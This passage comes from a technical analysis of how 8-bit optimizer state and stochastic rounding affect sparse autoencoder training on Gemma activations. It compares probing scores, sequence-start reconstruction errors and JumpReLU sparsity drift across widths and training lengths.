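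It's unclear which numbers chanind-goodfire rounded stochastically. The write-up describes stochastic rounding as an addition to the 8-bit optimizer state. But *Add BF16 stochastic rounding option for optimizers* (gau-nernst, 2024) describes an option in the same software library that applies only to bf16 weights, when the optimizer writes their new values back. Rounding to nearest causes trouble there too, because it cancels small weight updates, as *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) explains. If Goodfire used that option, Adam's averages were still rounded to nearest, and the erased moves described above can't be the whole cause of the failure. Anyone copying the remedy should check which numbers their version rounds stochastically.

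### Twelve autoencoders at one precision

chanind-goodfire also varied width and training length, using bf16 weights and int8 state throughout. In each cell below, the first number is the probing AUROC. The second is the error on sequence-start tokens divided by the same autoencoder's error on ordinary tokens.

| Latents | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
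| 32,768 | 0.785 / 8 | 0.786 / 15 | 0.784 / 33 | 0.785 / 147 |
| 131,072 | 0.790 / 20 | 0.784 / 40 | 0.792 / 51 | 0.778 / 568 |
| 524,288 | 0.778 / 270 | 0.780 / 304 | 0.775 / 5,508 | 0.781 / 2,286 |

From the top left to the bottom right, width grows 16-fold and training data 8-fold, so encoder compute grows 128-fold. Total compute, including the language model, grows about 16-fold with sparse kernels. All the probing scores lie within 0.017 of each other, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.028 according to chanind-goodfire. The scores therefore show no detectable benefit from the extra compute, although OpenAI's probe loss did improve with width. Judged by these scores, training the smallest autoencoder would appear to cut encoder compute 128-fold at equal quality.

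A real gain could still be too small for the test to detect. Probes on Gemma's raw activations scored 0.926, about 0.14 above these autoencoders, so a difference of 0.028 would close a fifth of that gap.

The error ratios in the same table differ by a factor of 690 and generally rise with both width and data. The exact factor means little, because only two of the twelve cells average three seeds, and the ratio of 5,508 comes from one run. The table has no full-precision autoencoders, so it can't show how much of the rise is due to 8-bit state. Some of the rise would happen without 8-bit state, since the ratio also rose with full precision, from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17 at 131,072.

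The 23-fold penalty may also depend on width. At 455 million tokens, the 8-bit ratios for those two widths are 33 and 51. chanind-goodfire doesn't specify how much data the wider full-precision run used, but if both full-precision runs used about as much, 8-bit state raised the ratio 12-fold at the smaller width and 3-fold at the larger. A few matched pairs of wide autoencoders would show whether width matters.

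The error might grow with width because BatchTopK changes how it selects latents after training. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the software Goodfire used, the finished autoencoder uses fixed thresholds instead of selecting across a batch. An activation 14 times as long as usual produces much larger pre-activations, so many more latents may pass their thresholds, and a wider autoencoder has more latents that could pass. chanind-goodfire did not test this explanation.

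The ratios may also exaggerate how badly these autoencoders perform. Gemma's sequence-start activations have about 188 times the squared length of ordinary ones. Seven of the twelve ratios are below 188, so if the ratios compare plain squared errors, the autoencoder in those cases reconstructs sequence starts better, relative to their size, than ordinary tokens. Comparisons between precision settings on the same tokens don't have this problem.

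### When precision changes the sparsity

Low precision also caused the drift in L0 mentioned earlier for Goodfire's JumpReLU autoencoders. The full-precision run ended with 17 active latents per token, the run with 8-bit state ended with 70, and the run with 8-bit state and stochastic rounding ended with 86. The thresholds start low, and training has to raise them to switch latents off. Measurements during training showed that 8-bit state made the thresholds move about 13 times less per step, so more latents stayed on.

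The low-precision run with 86 active latents had five times as many as the full-precision run, so its error could be lower even if low precision had damaged its dictionary. Comparing the runs by their intended sparsity would not help either, because the full-precision run was the furthest from the target of 100 active latents.

Keeping Adam's averages for the thresholds in full precision fixed most of the problem. In a shorter test, this gave an L0 of 27, compared with 20 when everything used full precision and 331 when all the optimizer state was 8-bit. The test used only one seed, but the fix is easy to try because it needs only about 0.2 megabytes of extra memory for 32,768 thresholds. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that thresholds can also fail to train when the bandwidth, a setting that smooths their gradient, is too small. Any comparison of JumpReLU autoencoders should therefore report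 the L0 that each run reached.

### Is the sequence-start test fair?

Researchers normally leave sequence starts out of training. Google's team did so for Gemma Scope, and also left out end markers and padding. A 23-fold error on sequence starts does not affect a researcher who only reads latents on ordinary tokens, and who may never notice it. A researcher who splices in reconstructions can avoid the error by keeping the original activation at the first position.

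It matters more if the autoencoder is meant to replace the activation at every position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that extreme activations stay nearly constant across layers and effectively act as extra parameters of the model. Reconstructing them badly could disturb the predictions for many later tokens. chanind-goodfire measured reconstruction error on these tokens but not the resulting rise in language-model loss, so the size of that effect is unknown.

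Skipping the first position doesn't always remove the extreme activations either. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Training on these tokens causes the opposite problem. At the activation lengths measured in Qwen2.5-3B, one sequence-start token in a 1,024-token passage would account for about three quarters of the total squared length, so the overall error would depend mostly on that token. Reporting the error separately for extreme and ordinary tokens avoids both problems.

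The sequence-start test is good at detecting differences between autoencoders that match in everything except precision. It would be a poor way to choose a width or training length, because the smallest autoencoder with the least training scores best on it.

The test also doesn't show whether low precision harms latents for rare concepts, which are a main reason to train a wide autoencoder, because sequence starts occur in every passage and are rare only as a share of tokens. Evidence from compressing language models is mixed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression disproportionately harmed rare examples, while *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that compression harmed common knowledge proportionally more than rare knowledge across eleven methods. A more direct test would group ordinary tokens by how often they appear in the training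 data and compare the error in each group. Another would check how many of the full-precision autoencoder's rarest latents have a close match in the 8-bit one, using the match rate between two full-precision seeds as the baseline.
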